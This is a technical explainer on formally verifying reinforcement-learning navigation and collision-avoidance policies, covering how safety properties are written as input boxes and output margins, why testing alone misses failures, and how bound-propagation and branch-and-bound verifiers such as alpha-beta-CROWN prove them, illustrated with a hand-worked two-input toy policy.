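# Verifying the input-output properties of neural network policies and using the results to train them

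## Policies, properties and the question a verifier answers

Neural network verification uses algorithms to prove facts about what a network computes. A verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. It either proves that the condition holds for every input in the set or finds an input that breaks it. The set usually contains infinitely many points, so testing them one at a time cannot prove that the condition holds for all of them. An early success was *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which analysed 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It proved several properties, for instance that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

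Networks that control things often come out of reinforcement learning, a way of training by trial and error in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to receive more. A verifier can certify such a network once training has finished, and its results can also steer the training. (Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is something else despite the name: there a checker inspects a language model's answers, for instance by running the code in them, and not the network.)

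### How a policy learns

A reinforcement learning problem has an agent and an environment. At each time step the agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The usual formal model is the Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for the probability of each next state, a reward function and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. If the rewards along one run are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the return of that run is

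r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

so a reward counts for less the later it comes. A policy maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. Training searches for a policy whose expected return is as high as possible.

In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, which can be small. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) steered a wheeled robot with a network of nine inputs: seven laser distance readings, plus the angle and distance to the target. The network has two hidden layers of 16 units and three outputs, which score the actions "forward", "left" and "right". Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant called a bias, and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output layer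 does not apply the ReLU. The network has 483 adjustable weights and biases. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that it is an ordinary linear function as long as the same units stay on (positive input) and the same units stay off, and exact verification of ReLU networks relies on this property.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the network's parameters θ directly. The agent plays some episodes, drawing its actions at random from the policy's probabilities π(a|s), and then moves θ a small step along the average of

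Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) · Aₜ

Following the gradient term makes action aₜ more probable in state sₜ. The weight Aₜ measures how much better the outcome was than expected after that action, so actions that turned out well become more likely. Large steps tend to wreck the policy. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular remedy, removes the incentive to move an action's probability further from its old value once the two differ by more than a set fraction, commonly 20 percent. PPO estimates Aₜ using a second network, the critic, which learns to predict returns.

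Nothing in this procedure mentions safety. The standard way to add it is a cost function beside the reward. Because it is hard to put a number on the risk of a near miss, designers mostly fall back on an indicator cost, which is positive when the agent does something unsafe, such as hitting a wall, and 0 otherwise. Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, set out the two usual ways to use it. A designer can subtract the cost from the reward as a penalty. Or the designer can impose a constraint: maximise the expected return J_r while the expected discounted cost J_C stays at or below a threshold t. The usual method for solving the constrained problem turns the constraint back into a penalty with an adjustable price λ ≥ 0, the Lagrange multiplier:

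maximise J_r − λ(J_C − t)

Training raises λ when the cost exceeds t and lowers λ when the cost is below t. PPO with this addition is called Lagrangian PPO.

Marchesini and colleagues motivate their method with a weakness of indicator costs. The cost is 0 everywhere except at an accident, so the agent needs many accidents to learn where they happen, and a collision at one spot gives it no information about the spots around it. The constraint also applies only to the average cost, so a policy can satisfy J_C ≤ t and still drive into the wall every time from particular states.

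### The verification problem

A property replaces the average with a demand on every input. It consists of a precondition, the set X of inputs that it covers, and a postcondition, the set Y of acceptable outputs. X is usually a box, with one interval per input. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, state the verification problem for a network f as deciding whether

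x ∈ X implies f(x) ∈ Y

A counterexample is any x in X for which f(x) lies outside Y. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives a typical example in which a robot has an obstacle directly ahead. The precondition is a small box of sensor readings around that situation, and the postcondition is that "forward" must not have the highest score. Checking this property does not require a model of the robot's motion or the room, because the property is step-wise, meaning that it concerns a single decision and not what the environment does next.

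Many solvers take the negation of the wanted property and search for an input that satisfies it. "SAT", short for satisfiable, then means that the solver found a counterexample, and "UNSAT" means that it proved the property.

### A policy small enough to verify by hand

Take a robot with two inputs and two actions. The first input, d, is the distance to the obstacle ahead, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The second, g, says how directly the goal lies ahead, from −1 (behind the robot) to 1 (straight in front). The score for "turn" is b + ReLU(g − d) and the score for "forward" is ReLU(g), where b is a trainable bias. The margin of "turn" over "forward" is the difference:

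m(d, g) = b + ReLU(g − d) − ReLU(g)

The property is that the robot turns when an obstacle is near, which means the margin must be positive for every d in [0, 0.2] and every g in [−1, 1].

Since d is never negative, there are three cases.

- If g ≤ 0, both ReLUs give 0 and m = b.
- If 0 < g ≤ d, the first ReLU gives 0 and the second gives g, so m = b − g.
- If g > d, both are on, and m = b + (g − d) − g = b − d.

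A single formula covers all three:

m(d, g) = b − min(max(g, 0), d)

Inside the box, the subtracted term is at most d, and d is at most 0.2. The term reaches 0.2 when d = 0.2 and g is at least 0.2. The smallest margin is therefore b − 0.2, and the property holds exactly when b exceeds 0.2. If b = 0.1, the point d = 0.2, g = 0.5 is a counterexample, because the margin there is 0.1 + 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.1 and the robot drives toward the obstacle.

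But b can also be too high. In open space with the goal ahead (d = 1, g = 1), the robot should drive, but the margin is b − 1, so a bias above 1 makes it turn on the spot forever while still satisfying the property. The reward favors a lower b and the property requires a higher one, and nothing in particular makes training on the reward alone stop at 0.21 instead of 0.19.

### Sound, complete and hard

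A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a correct verdict and never has to report "unknown". Liu and colleagues cover only sound methods in their survey, but some of these are incomplete because they replace the exact set of possible outputs with a larger, simpler one that is quicker to compute. Giving up completeness for speed is reasonable, but giving up soundness makes a "proved" verdict unreliable. For example, a program that declares a property proved after a thousand random inputs pass is unsound, because an untested input could still violate the property.

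Complete verification takes a lot of computation because of the ReLUs. A direct approach treats each ReLU's "on" and "off" states as separate cases, so n ReLUs give up to 2ⁿ linear problems, as Katz and colleagues noted. The toy policy has two ReLUs and so four on/off patterns, one of which is impossible because g − d cannot be positive when g is negative. The navigation network, with 32 hidden units, has over four billion patterns, and each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs.

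A cleverer method probably can't avoid the explosion in general, because finding a counterexample is NP-complete for ReLU networks. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose solutions can be checked quickly, and nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case of them quickly. Katz and colleagues announced the result in 2017. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) repaired gaps in both halves of the proof and showed that the problem stays hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

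*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives a clean version of the hardness proof. It starts from 3SAT, the standard NP-complete problem of finding truth values that satisfy many clauses of the form "A or B or C". If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. (A negated variable enters as 1 − a.) A network can compute this for each of k clauses, and the sum equals k exactly when all the clauses hold. Another expression, ReLU(r − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − r) − 0.5, equals 0 only at r = 0 and r = 1, so the output condition can use it to force every input to be 0 or 1. Any program that can always find an input producing a given output of such a network can therefore solve 3SAT.

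Proving that no counterexample exists is the complementary problem, which Bollig classes as coNP-complete. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it once, but there may be no comparably short proof that none exists.

These are worst-case results. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem can be solved in polynomial time when the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, and Katz and colleagues found that in practice their solver could ignore many of the ReLUs. The theoretical results are less favorable for policies with memory, such as recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next. Bollig proves that a basic question about these networks is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it in every case.

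### Why a clean test record is not enough

Running a policy many times and counting the accidents is not a reliable way to show that it is safe. The best evidence for this comes from *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024). They trained more than 250 agents with PPO on each of two navigation tasks. For the simpler task, they ran the five best through 100 random trials each and recorded no collisions, but a verifier found unsafe inputs for all five. None of the hundreds of trained policies they formally analysed was safe on its whole input domain. When they measured the same five again for a comparison with a runtime safeguard, the unprotected policies collided at rates between 0.21 and 0.62 percent. If those percentages count trials, each policy was more likely than not to complete 100 trials without a collision, so a clean run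 was no evidence of safety at that level.

The toy policy shows the same effect. When b = 0.199, just short of what the property needs, the failing inputs fill about 0.2 percent of the box, and 100 uniformly random points have about an 82 percent chance of missing them all. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that real failures can also be concentrated in small regions of the input space, which ordinary testing is unlikely to hit.

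An average also depends on where the test episodes come from. In *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023) trained 16 policies for Cartpole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart. All 16 were trained on a short platform and earned high rewards there. On a much longer platform, with the cart starting far from where it had started in training, 11 of them did poorly or only moderately well, which could not be predicted from their training scores.

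A counterexample can be any input that satisfies the precondition, including a state the robot may never reach. A "violated" result is therefore weaker evidence of real accidents than a recorded crash. A proof of a step-wise property also does not show that the robot ever reaches its goal. Test episodes remain necessary for measuring performance, although they cannot show that a property holds for every input.

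### Why verify before training ends

The simplest way to use a verifier is to filter policies after training. Amir and colleagues kept 780 policies for their navigation robot that had success rates of at least 96 percent and looked interchangeable, then used verification to tell them apart. Filtering works only if some policy passes, and in the shielding experiments none passed on the full domain. In that case, one can discard the policy and train again, with no reason to expect a better result, or add a shield, a component that overrides unsafe actions as they come up. The conventional shield that Corsi and colleagues tested prevented every collision, but it had to check every step, and the overhead was 31- to 40-fold.

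A verification result that arrives during training can still change the policy. It also fills the gap that indicator costs leave, because a verifier can check what the policy would do throughout a region around an obstacle without the robot having to enter that region or crash. But the network changes with every update, so each result goes out of date almost at once. Corsi and colleagues observed in their study of adversarial inputs that the unsafe regions moved unpredictably during training. A check from many updates ago may report a failure that the policy no longer has and miss one that it has since acquired.

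## Writing the properties the policy must satisfy

Before a verifier can check "with an obstacle close ahead, do not go forward", someone must set a numerical threshold for "close", decide which inputs count as "ahead", and write "do not go forward" as a condition on the network's outputs. The verifier does not check these choices, so if they are wrong, a valid proof will establish a different property from the one intended.

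### From a sentence to a box

Marchesini and colleagues wrote this property for the Turtlebot3, a small wheeled robot that has to reach a target without a map. Its policy has 13 inputs. Eleven of them, x₀ to x₁₀, are laser distance readings scaled to run from 0 to 1, and x₅ is the one that points straight ahead. The other two give the distance and heading of the goal. Each action a is a combination of forward speed and turning speed, and action 4 drives forward. The property is:

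x₅ ∈ [0, 0.05], the other ten readings ∈ [0, 1], x₁₁ and x₁₂ ∈ [−1, 1] ⟹ a ≠ 4

Only the front reading has a real restriction, and the rest may take any value. The goal's position is unrestricted because the property must also hold when the goal lies behind the obstacle, which is when the reward most strongly encourages the robot to move forward. Two companion properties forbid turning left or right when an obstacle is close on that side.

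Marchesini and colleagues chose 0.05 by measuring the smallest scaled distance at which the robot can still turn away from an obstacle in front while moving at top speed. A faster robot would need a larger threshold. At a reading of 0.06, however, the property still allows "forward", and if one step covers 0.02, the robot ends up at 0.04, too close to turn away. Unless the measured turning distance already includes the distance covered in one step, the threshold should be the sum of the two.

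The same English sentence can also produce a far smaller box. *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2023) gives an example for a robot with five laser readings. The box puts the front reading in [0, 0.05], its two neighbors in [0.03, 0.08] and the two outermost readings in [0.95, 1]. Each interval is 0.05 wide, so the box takes up 0.05⁵ of the space of possible readings, or about one part in 3.2 million, compared with one part in 20 for the Turtlebot3 box. A proof on the smaller box covers only one particular obstacle in otherwise open space, rather than every scene with something close in front, many of which no room could produce.

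### Forbidding an action

The robot takes the action with the highest score, so "never choose action k" means that at every point of the box some other action must outscore k. Marchesini and colleagues append a layer to the network that computes the difference yᵢ − yₖ for every action i. In their worked example the scores are 3, 1 and 2 and the first action is the forbidden one, so the new layer outputs 0, −2 and −1. None of these is positive, which means that the policy picks the forbidden action. Leaving out the zero that k always gets against itself, the largest difference is the margin:

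m(x) = max over i ≠ k of (yᵢ(x) − yₖ(x))

It is −1 here, and it is positive exactly when the property holds. (The formula in their paper asks for yₖ < yᵢ for every i, which would make the forbidden action the worst of all. Their algorithm counts a failure only when k comes out on top, and that is what the sentence means.)

Earlier verification work mostly used another form, in which a single output must lie in an interval [c, d]. That suits a speed limit on a motor, but it fits a choice between actions badly. In 2021 Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed writing the postcondition as a comparison, yⱼ > yᵢ. In their example a robot has four distance readings and can turn right (y₀) or left (y₁). At top speed it needs 0.07 m to avoid an obstacle by turning the other way, which gives:

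x₀ ∈ [0, 0.07], x₁, x₂, x₃ ∈ (0.07, 1] ⟹ y₀ < y₁

If the ranges of two outputs overlap, they do not show which output is larger at a given input, even when the ranges are exact. In the toy policy from the previous section with b = 0.3, the score for "turn" runs from 0.3 to 1.3 over the box and the score for "forward" runs from 0 to 1. These ranges overlap, yet the margin never drops below 0.1, so the property holds. This is because "forward" scores high only where "turn" also scores high. The difference between the scores reflects that connection, while their separate ranges do not.

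With more than two actions, "always choose j" is a much stronger requirement than "never choose k", because j's output must be higher than all the others, while k's must only be lower than at least one other. Corsi and colleagues use the weaker form for a robot arm with six joints and two outputs per joint, one for each direction of rotation. If a joint is at the limit of its range, the output that would push it past the limit must be lower than at least one other output, regardless of the state of the other joints and the target.

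Some policies output the command itself, such as a speed, so there are no scores to rank. For these policies, Marzari's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*, checks the action values directly. The property "at most 0.1 forward speed near an obstacle" has the margin 0.1 − y, where y is the forward speed. Forbidding a specific command requires a tolerance, because otherwise an output that differs only in the last digit would satisfy the property. In a drone task, Marchesini and colleagues forbade any action similar to the one that had led to trouble, judging similarity "up to decimal precision".

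These encodings all describe a deterministic policy. PPO samples its actions during training, so a policy that satisfies "never forward", in the sense that forward never gets the top score, may still drive forward in a fair share of its attempts.

### VNN-LIB and ACAS Xu

Most verifiers read properties in a text format called VNN-LIB. The network sits in a separate file, usually in ONNX, a common format for trained networks, so the verifier can analyse the same file that the robot runs. Leaving out the line with the version number, and assuming five actions numbered 0 to 4, the navigation property looks like this in version 2.0:

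```
(declare-network policy
  (declare-input X real [13])
  (declare-output Y real [5]))

(assert (>= X[5] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[5] 0.05))
; ... two such lines for each of the other 12 inputs

(assert (>= Y[4] Y[0]))
(assert (>= Y[4] Y[1]))
(assert (>= Y[4] Y[2]))
(assert (>= Y[4] Y[3]))
```

The last four lines negate the wanted property by stating that action 4 scores at least as high as every other action. Any input that satisfies every line is therefore a counterexample. Fixing a convention helps because the literature has no standard one. Corsi and colleagues, for instance, write "SAT" for a property that holds, the reverse of the usage in most solvers.

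Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB had no formal grammar, and solvers ended up using incompatible variants. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the version's defects, along with the lack of number types and the restriction to one network with one input and one output. Daggitt (2025) announced version 2.0 on December 14, 2025, in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*. The new version has a formal grammar, a precise definition of what each query means and ready-made parsers. Verifiers that follow it can report which parts of the language they support, and VNN-LIB collects these reports in a searchable database.

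Two of the changes matter for policies. First, the word "real" in a query explicitly allows the solver to treat the network as a function on exact real numbers. The deployed network computes with rounded numbers, so the query's author accepts the risk that a proof with a tiny margin may not survive rounding. Second, a query can declare the same network twice with different inputs. Users can then check whether moving an obstacle closer, with everything else fixed, can ever raise the score for "forward". In version 1.0, they had to merge the copies into one file first, so they verified a different file from the one they deployed.

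The standard example is ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system that Katz and colleagues analysed. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two speeds. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right. In their networks, the advisory with the lowest score is chosen, so "never advise clear of conflict" means that its score must not be the minimum. Reusing the robot's encoding without adjusting for this would verify the wrong property.

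Researchers usually test ACAS Xu networks against the same 15 properties, but satisfying them all does not rule out collisions. Corsi and colleagues took a network that satisfies all 15 and estimated its collision rate at 0.56 percent by comparing its advice with the correct advice in a dataset of dangerous encounters. They then wrote two broad properties, which forbid turning left when an intruder is close on the left and turning right when one is close on the right. A network that violated these on about 5 percent of the region they cover had an estimated collision rate of 0.72 percent. This compares only two networks, but it suggests that a couple of broad properties, even imperfectly satisfied, can be nearly as informative about safety as a long list of narrow ones. ACAS Xu is also a poor benchmark for choosing a verifier. Marzari and colleagues report in their survey that many tools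 perform about equally on it but differ on policies trained with reinforcement learning.

### Collecting properties during training

A hand-written list of properties has gaps, and a policy in training can expose them by failing in ways its designer did not foresee. Marchesini and colleagues therefore generate another property whenever the robot reaches an unsafe state. The precondition is a box of fixed size around that state, and the postcondition forbids the action that the robot took.

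To see whether the generated property was needed, Marchesini and colleagues counted how many properties applied each time the robot met an unsafe state in a room with fixed obstacles. With only the hand-written properties, the average was below one, so at least some of the unsafe states lay outside every box, and there the properties gave training no information. With the generated property, the count is at least one by construction, so that half of the comparison is weak evidence. The average below one is more informative, because the three hand-written properties seem to cover every case for a robot that can hit things in front, to the left or to the right. The count also grew during training, which Marchesini and colleagues take as a sign that the remaining unsafe states were awkward corners where several properties apply at once.

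Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli's method, CROP, replaces this single extra property with a collection. When the robot collides at step t, CROP goes back to the state at step t − 1 and forbids the action taken there throughout a small box of inputs. The box covers [xᵢ − ε, xᵢ] for each input xᵢ, with a small ε. Marzari explains in his thesis that the box extends only downward to leave out situations that cannot occur. This makes sense for a laser reading, because a smaller value means that the obstacle is closer and the same action is no safer. The box can still include impossible states, though. If ε is 0.05 and the reading is 0.02, it extends down to −0.03 unless it is clipped at zero.

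Collisions produce many near-duplicate boxes, so CROP merges those that forbid the same action and describe similar situations. It keeps two boxes separate if, for at least one input, one box's interval lies in a danger zone such as [0, 0.09] and the gap between the two intervals exceeds a threshold of 0.1. For example, if one box has an obstacle at [0.04, 0.09] and the other has [0.95, 1] for the same reading, the gap is 0.86 and the boxes stay separate. Otherwise, CROP merges them, using the smaller lower limit and the larger upper limit for every input. If the robot crashes into the same wall once with its left side open and once with it half blocked, the merged interval for the left reading covers both cases, and the property no longer depends much on what is to the left.

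But a merged box also covers many inputs that nobody has observed. Suppose two boxes of equal size are offset by half their width in each of the robot's 21 laser readings. The merged box is 1.5 times as wide in each of those dimensions, so its volume is about 5,000 (1.5²¹) times that of either original, and the two originals fill only about 0.04 percent of it. The method treats the action as unsafe in the other 99.96 percent as well. CROP empties its collection at the start of every episode, mainly to keep it from growing too large, and this also keeps bad merges from accumulating.

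*Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Cicalese and colleagues, 2025) developed the approach further. Marzari's thesis includes a version of this work and compares CROP with 15 hand-written properties in the room with fixed obstacles. Training with the collected properties alone led to more goals reached and fewer collisions than training with the hand-written ones. It also did better than training with the hand-written properties plus one generated property. Because CROP learns only from collisions that have happened, it cannot guarantee that the collection covers every danger, and the thesis does not claim that it does.

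### How properties go wrong

The Turtlebot3 box lets ten laser readings vary independently, although neighboring beams in a real room usually hit the same wall, so much of the box consists of scenes that cannot exist. The interval for the goal's distance, [−1, 1], may add to the problem. If the robot's software scales distance to run from 0 to 1, half the box describes a goal at a negative distance. Marzari's thesis uses (0, 1] for this input. Impossible states can produce counterexamples that nobody can reproduce in the simulator. However, a state can also be missing from the logs merely because it is rare. Corsi and colleagues plotted 10,000 episodes of the pole-balancing task Cartpole and found that the violations lay among states the policy seldom met. Violations in rare states still matter, unlike those in impossible states, but a box does not distinguish between the two.

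Boxes can also be too narrow. In the example with 0.07 m, the other three readings must all exceed 0.07, so the property does not cover a robot with obstacles on two sides. The front property of the Turtlebot3 restricts only x₅, so it misses a table leg that shows up on x₄. In such cases verification succeeds but the robot still collides, so the count from the ablation is worth keeping during any training run. An unsafe state that no property covers indicates that a box is missing or too small.

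Properties that are each reasonable can be impossible to satisfy together. If a robot can only go forward, left or right, and each of the three navigation properties restricts one reading to [0, 0.05], then all three apply in a dead end. Every action is forbidden there, so no network can satisfy the whole list. The overlap makes up 0.05², or 0.25 percent, of each box, and the policy breaks one of the properties at every point in it, so the three failure shares add up to at least 0.25 percent however long training runs. A designer can find such conflicts before training a network by intersecting the boxes and checking whether an allowed action remains. Adding an action that stops the robot resolves the conflict, but a policy can then satisfy any list of forbidden movements by staying in place. In the thesis, a policy trained with Lagrangian PPO failed the property about right turns on 0.5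 percent of the region, against 1.81 percent for CROP, but Marzari found that it was staying in place. Corsi and colleagues included a property that requires a movement instead of forbidding one. The robot must go straight when the target is ahead and no obstacle is in sight.

Generated properties can also forbid the wrong action, because they target the last one before a failure. If a robot enters a narrow gap too fast, the mistake may lie ten steps back, and by the final step every action ends in a collision. CROP goes back one step and forbids whatever the robot did there. On the next attempt, the robot tries another action, crashes again, and CROP adds another prohibition. Eventually the properties forbid every action at that spot but none at the entrance to the gap. If a moving obstacle runs into a robot that is correctly standing still, the new property forbids standing still. Marchesini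 and colleagues acknowledge that their generated property ignores states in which several actions are unsafe, but none of these authors measured how often a property forbids the wrong action. One could check this in a simulator by returning to the state before the collision and trying the other actions. If they all fail too, the property should apply to an earlier state.

For camera images, a box that sets an interval around each pixel describes the same picture with added noise, but not the same corridor with the obstacle ten centimeters closer, because that changes thousands of pixels in a coordinated way. Marzari notes that verification work on vision mostly studies robustness to noise for this reason, and that describing related situations would need strong additional assumptions, such as a model of how the world looks.

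His thesis avoids the problem in one application, a simulated capsule that steers itself through the colon. The program divides the camera image into a 4×4 grid and gives the policy only the average brightness of each square. A bright square means the wall is close, so a box over these 16 inputs describes a recognizable situation. For example, if the squares along one edge lie in [0.8, 1] and the rest in [0, 0.6], the capsule must not steer toward that edge. The policies still reached the end of all four colon models. However, the properties cannot refer to anything smaller than a square, and an image with even one square between 0.6 and 0.8 falls outside all of them.

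## Checking a property: output bounds, splitting and exact solvers

Once a property is expressed as a box of inputs and a margin, the verifier must decide whether the margin stays positive everywhere in the box. Marzari and colleagues sort the methods into two families. The first searches for an input that breaks the property, and proves the property by ruling out every candidate. The second computes bounds on the outputs that hold throughout the box, and proves the property if even the worst value within those bounds is acceptable. The strongest tools combine both methods.

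The toy policy makes a good test case because its answer is already known. With b = 0.3, the margin of "turn" over "forward" is

m(d, g) = 0.3 + ReLU(g − d) − ReLU(g)

and the hand calculation put its smallest value over the box (d in [0, 0.2], g in [−1, 1]) at 0.1.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation tracks a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, starting from the box and moving through the network one layer at a time. Take a layer that computes z = Wx + c, where each input xⱼ lies between lⱼ and uⱼ. A neuron reaches its lowest value when the inputs with positive weights are as low as possible and those with negative weights are as high as possible:

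lower limit of zᵢ = cᵢ + Σⱼ max(Wᵢⱼ, 0)·lⱼ + Σⱼ min(Wᵢⱼ, 0)·uⱼ

Swapping l and u gives the upper limit. The ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it turns the interval [l, u] into [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)]. Computing all the bounds takes about as many operations as running the network twice.

In the toy policy, g − d lies in [−1.2, 1] and g lies in [−1, 1]. After the ReLUs, both intervals become [0, 1]. The lower limit of the margin is therefore 0.3 + 0 − 1 = −0.7, and the method fails to prove a property that is true.

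Like separate score ranges, the intervals lose the connection between the two neurons, which both depend on g. A margin of −0.7 is impossible because g would have to be at most 0.2 for the first ReLU and exactly 1 for the second. In deeper networks, these errors usually build up from layer to layer. The limits are still sound, so a positive lower limit would have proved the property.

### Linear relaxation

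Linear relaxation keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. It replaces every ReLU with two straight lines, one that never rises above the ReLU and one that never falls below it. If the ReLU's input z has limits l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, the ReLU is simply z or 0 and needs no approximation. The difficult neurons are the unstable ones, where l < 0 < u. For these, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the lines as

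αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over [l, u]. The slope α of the lower line can be any number from 0 to 1, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

The verifier then works backward from the output, a procedure known as backward substitution:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
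2. Replace each ReLU with a line. For a lower bound on the margin, use the lower line where the ReLU's weight is positive and the upper line where it is negative.
3. Replace each z with the weighted sum of the previous layer that it stands for.
4. Repeat until only the inputs are left, then take the minimum over the box by setting each input to one of its two ends.

In the toy policy, ReLU(g − d) has weight +1 and gets the lower line α(g − d). ReLU(g) has weight −1 and limits −1 and 1, so it gets the upper line 0.5g + 0.5. Substituting both gives

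m ≥ −0.2 + (α − 0.5)g − αd

The minimum of the right-hand side over the box is −0.2 − |α − 0.5| − 0.2α. This is −0.7 at α = 0, no better than the interval bound, and −0.9 at α = 1, which is worse. The best choice is α = 0.5, which cancels g and gives −0.3. This is much closer to 0.1, but it still doesn't prove the property.

The verifier needs limits l and u for every unstable neuron before it can draw the lines. Intervals give exact limits for the first hidden layer. For later layers, the verifier can run the same backward substitution from each neuron. Li and colleagues compare the running time of one such pass to that of an ordinary backward gradient pass.

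CROWN, the method behind this family of verifiers, computes the bound with fixed slopes. α-CROWN improves the slopes by gradient ascent on the lower bound. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop the ascent at any time without losing soundness. (The same gradients can also reach the network's weights, and certified training uses this.)

### Splitting the box

If the bound is too loose, the verifier can split the box and bound each part separately. This tightens the bound because lines fit a ReLU better over a shorter interval, and many neurons stop being unstable. Branch and bound repeats this step, keeping a list of undecided regions, removing each one whose lower bound is positive, and splitting the others. When the list is empty, the property holds on the whole box.

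Splitting the toy policy's box at g = 0 is enough. When g ≤ 0, both ReLUs are off and the margin is exactly 0.3. When g ≥ 0, ReLU(g) is just g, so only ReLU(g − d) needs a line:

m ≥ 0.3 + α(g − d) − g

With α = 1, g cancels and leaves 0.3 − d, which is at least 0.1. The best slope was 0.5 on the whole box but is 1 on this region, so optimising the slopes again for each region can tighten the bounds.

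| Region | Intervals | Linear relaxation, best α | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole box | −0.7 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| g ≤ 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| g ≥ 0 | −0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Intervals can also prove the property, but they need 14 regions instead of two if we repeatedly halve the range of g. That number depends on how narrowly the property holds. If b were 0.21, the smallest margin would be 0.01 and intervals would need about a hundred regions, while linear relaxation would still need two.

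The choice of which input to split makes a large difference. Li and colleagues describe two common rules. The first splits the input with the widest interval. The second uses the linear bound a·x + c that the verifier has just computed, and splits the input with the largest |aᵢ|(uᵢ − lᵢ), because that input contributes most to the bound's variation over the region. They usually prefer the second rule but note that it does not always help.

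The second rule fails badly on the toy policy. The first rule picks g, whose interval is ten times as wide as that of d, and the proof follows at once. In the bound with α = 0.5, g has a coefficient of 0 and d has a coefficient of −0.5, so the second rule picks d. Splitting d does not change the best slope, so g keeps its coefficient of 0 and the rule picks d again. The bound on the region next to d = 0.2 therefore stays at −0.3 however many times d is split. To guarantee an answer, a rule has to return to every input eventually.

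Splitting can also help when a policy has several actions, because the action that outscores "forward" may be "left" in one part of the box and "right" in another. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe, bounds each difference in scores separately and accepts a region once one difference has a positive lower bound. There may be no such difference on the whole box even when the property holds, but splitting can separate the part where "left" outscores "forward" from the part where "right" does.

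### Splitting on neurons

Splitting boxes takes much more computation when the network has many inputs. Halving each of the Turtlebot3 policy's 13 inputs once produces 8,192 regions. A verifier can instead split on an unstable neuron, with one branch where its input is at least 0 and another where it is at most 0. That ReLU is exactly linear in each branch. Once the verifier has fixed every unstable neuron, the whole network is linear and a linear program can find the exact minimum. The method is therefore complete for ReLU networks, though its running time is still exponential in the worst case.

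To choose which neuron to split, a verifier can estimate how much each one loosens the bound. The upper line is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is −ul/(u − l). This gap matters only if the bound uses the upper line. In the toy policy, the bound uses the upper line for ReLU(g), where the gap of 0.5 enters in full, but not for ReLU(g − d). Splitting on the sign of g, as before, is therefore the better choice.

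The other choice shows what β-CROWN does. Suppose the verifier splits on g − d and looks at the branch where g ≥ d. There, ReLU(g − d) equals g − d. Recomputing the limits of all the other neurons after every split would take too long, so existing tools mostly keep the old ones, as Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, explain. ReLU(g) then keeps its old upper line, and the bound is

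m ≥ −0.2 + 0.5g − d

Its minimum over the box is −0.9, which is worse than before the split, but that minimum occurs at g = −1 and d = 0.2, which is outside this branch. β-CROWN corrects for this by adding a term β(d − g) with β ≥ 0. In this branch, d − g is never positive, so the added term cannot raise the right-hand side and the bound remains valid. With β = 0.5, g cancels and the minimum rises to −0.3. In the branch where g ≤ d, the same technique raises the bound from −0.7 to −0.3. As with α, any permitted value of β gives a sound bound, and the verifier searches for the best one.

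Both branches are still undecided. Clip-and-Verify, an addition to α,β-CROWN, can decide them without another split by using the split condition to shrink the box. In the branch where g ≥ d, g cannot be negative because d is never negative, so the box shrinks to g in [0, 1]. ReLU(g) becomes exact and the bound rises to 0.1. In the branch where g ≤ d, g is at most 0.2, which also gives a bound of 0.1.

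Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping. Their second method, complete clipping, uses the conditions directly, rather than through a smaller box, to tighten the limits of selected neurons inside the network. It does this by finding the best β for each condition in turn. Both methods also work when the verifier splits on inputs. The linear bound on the margin often proves the property on only part of a region, and clipping removes some or all of that part before the next split.

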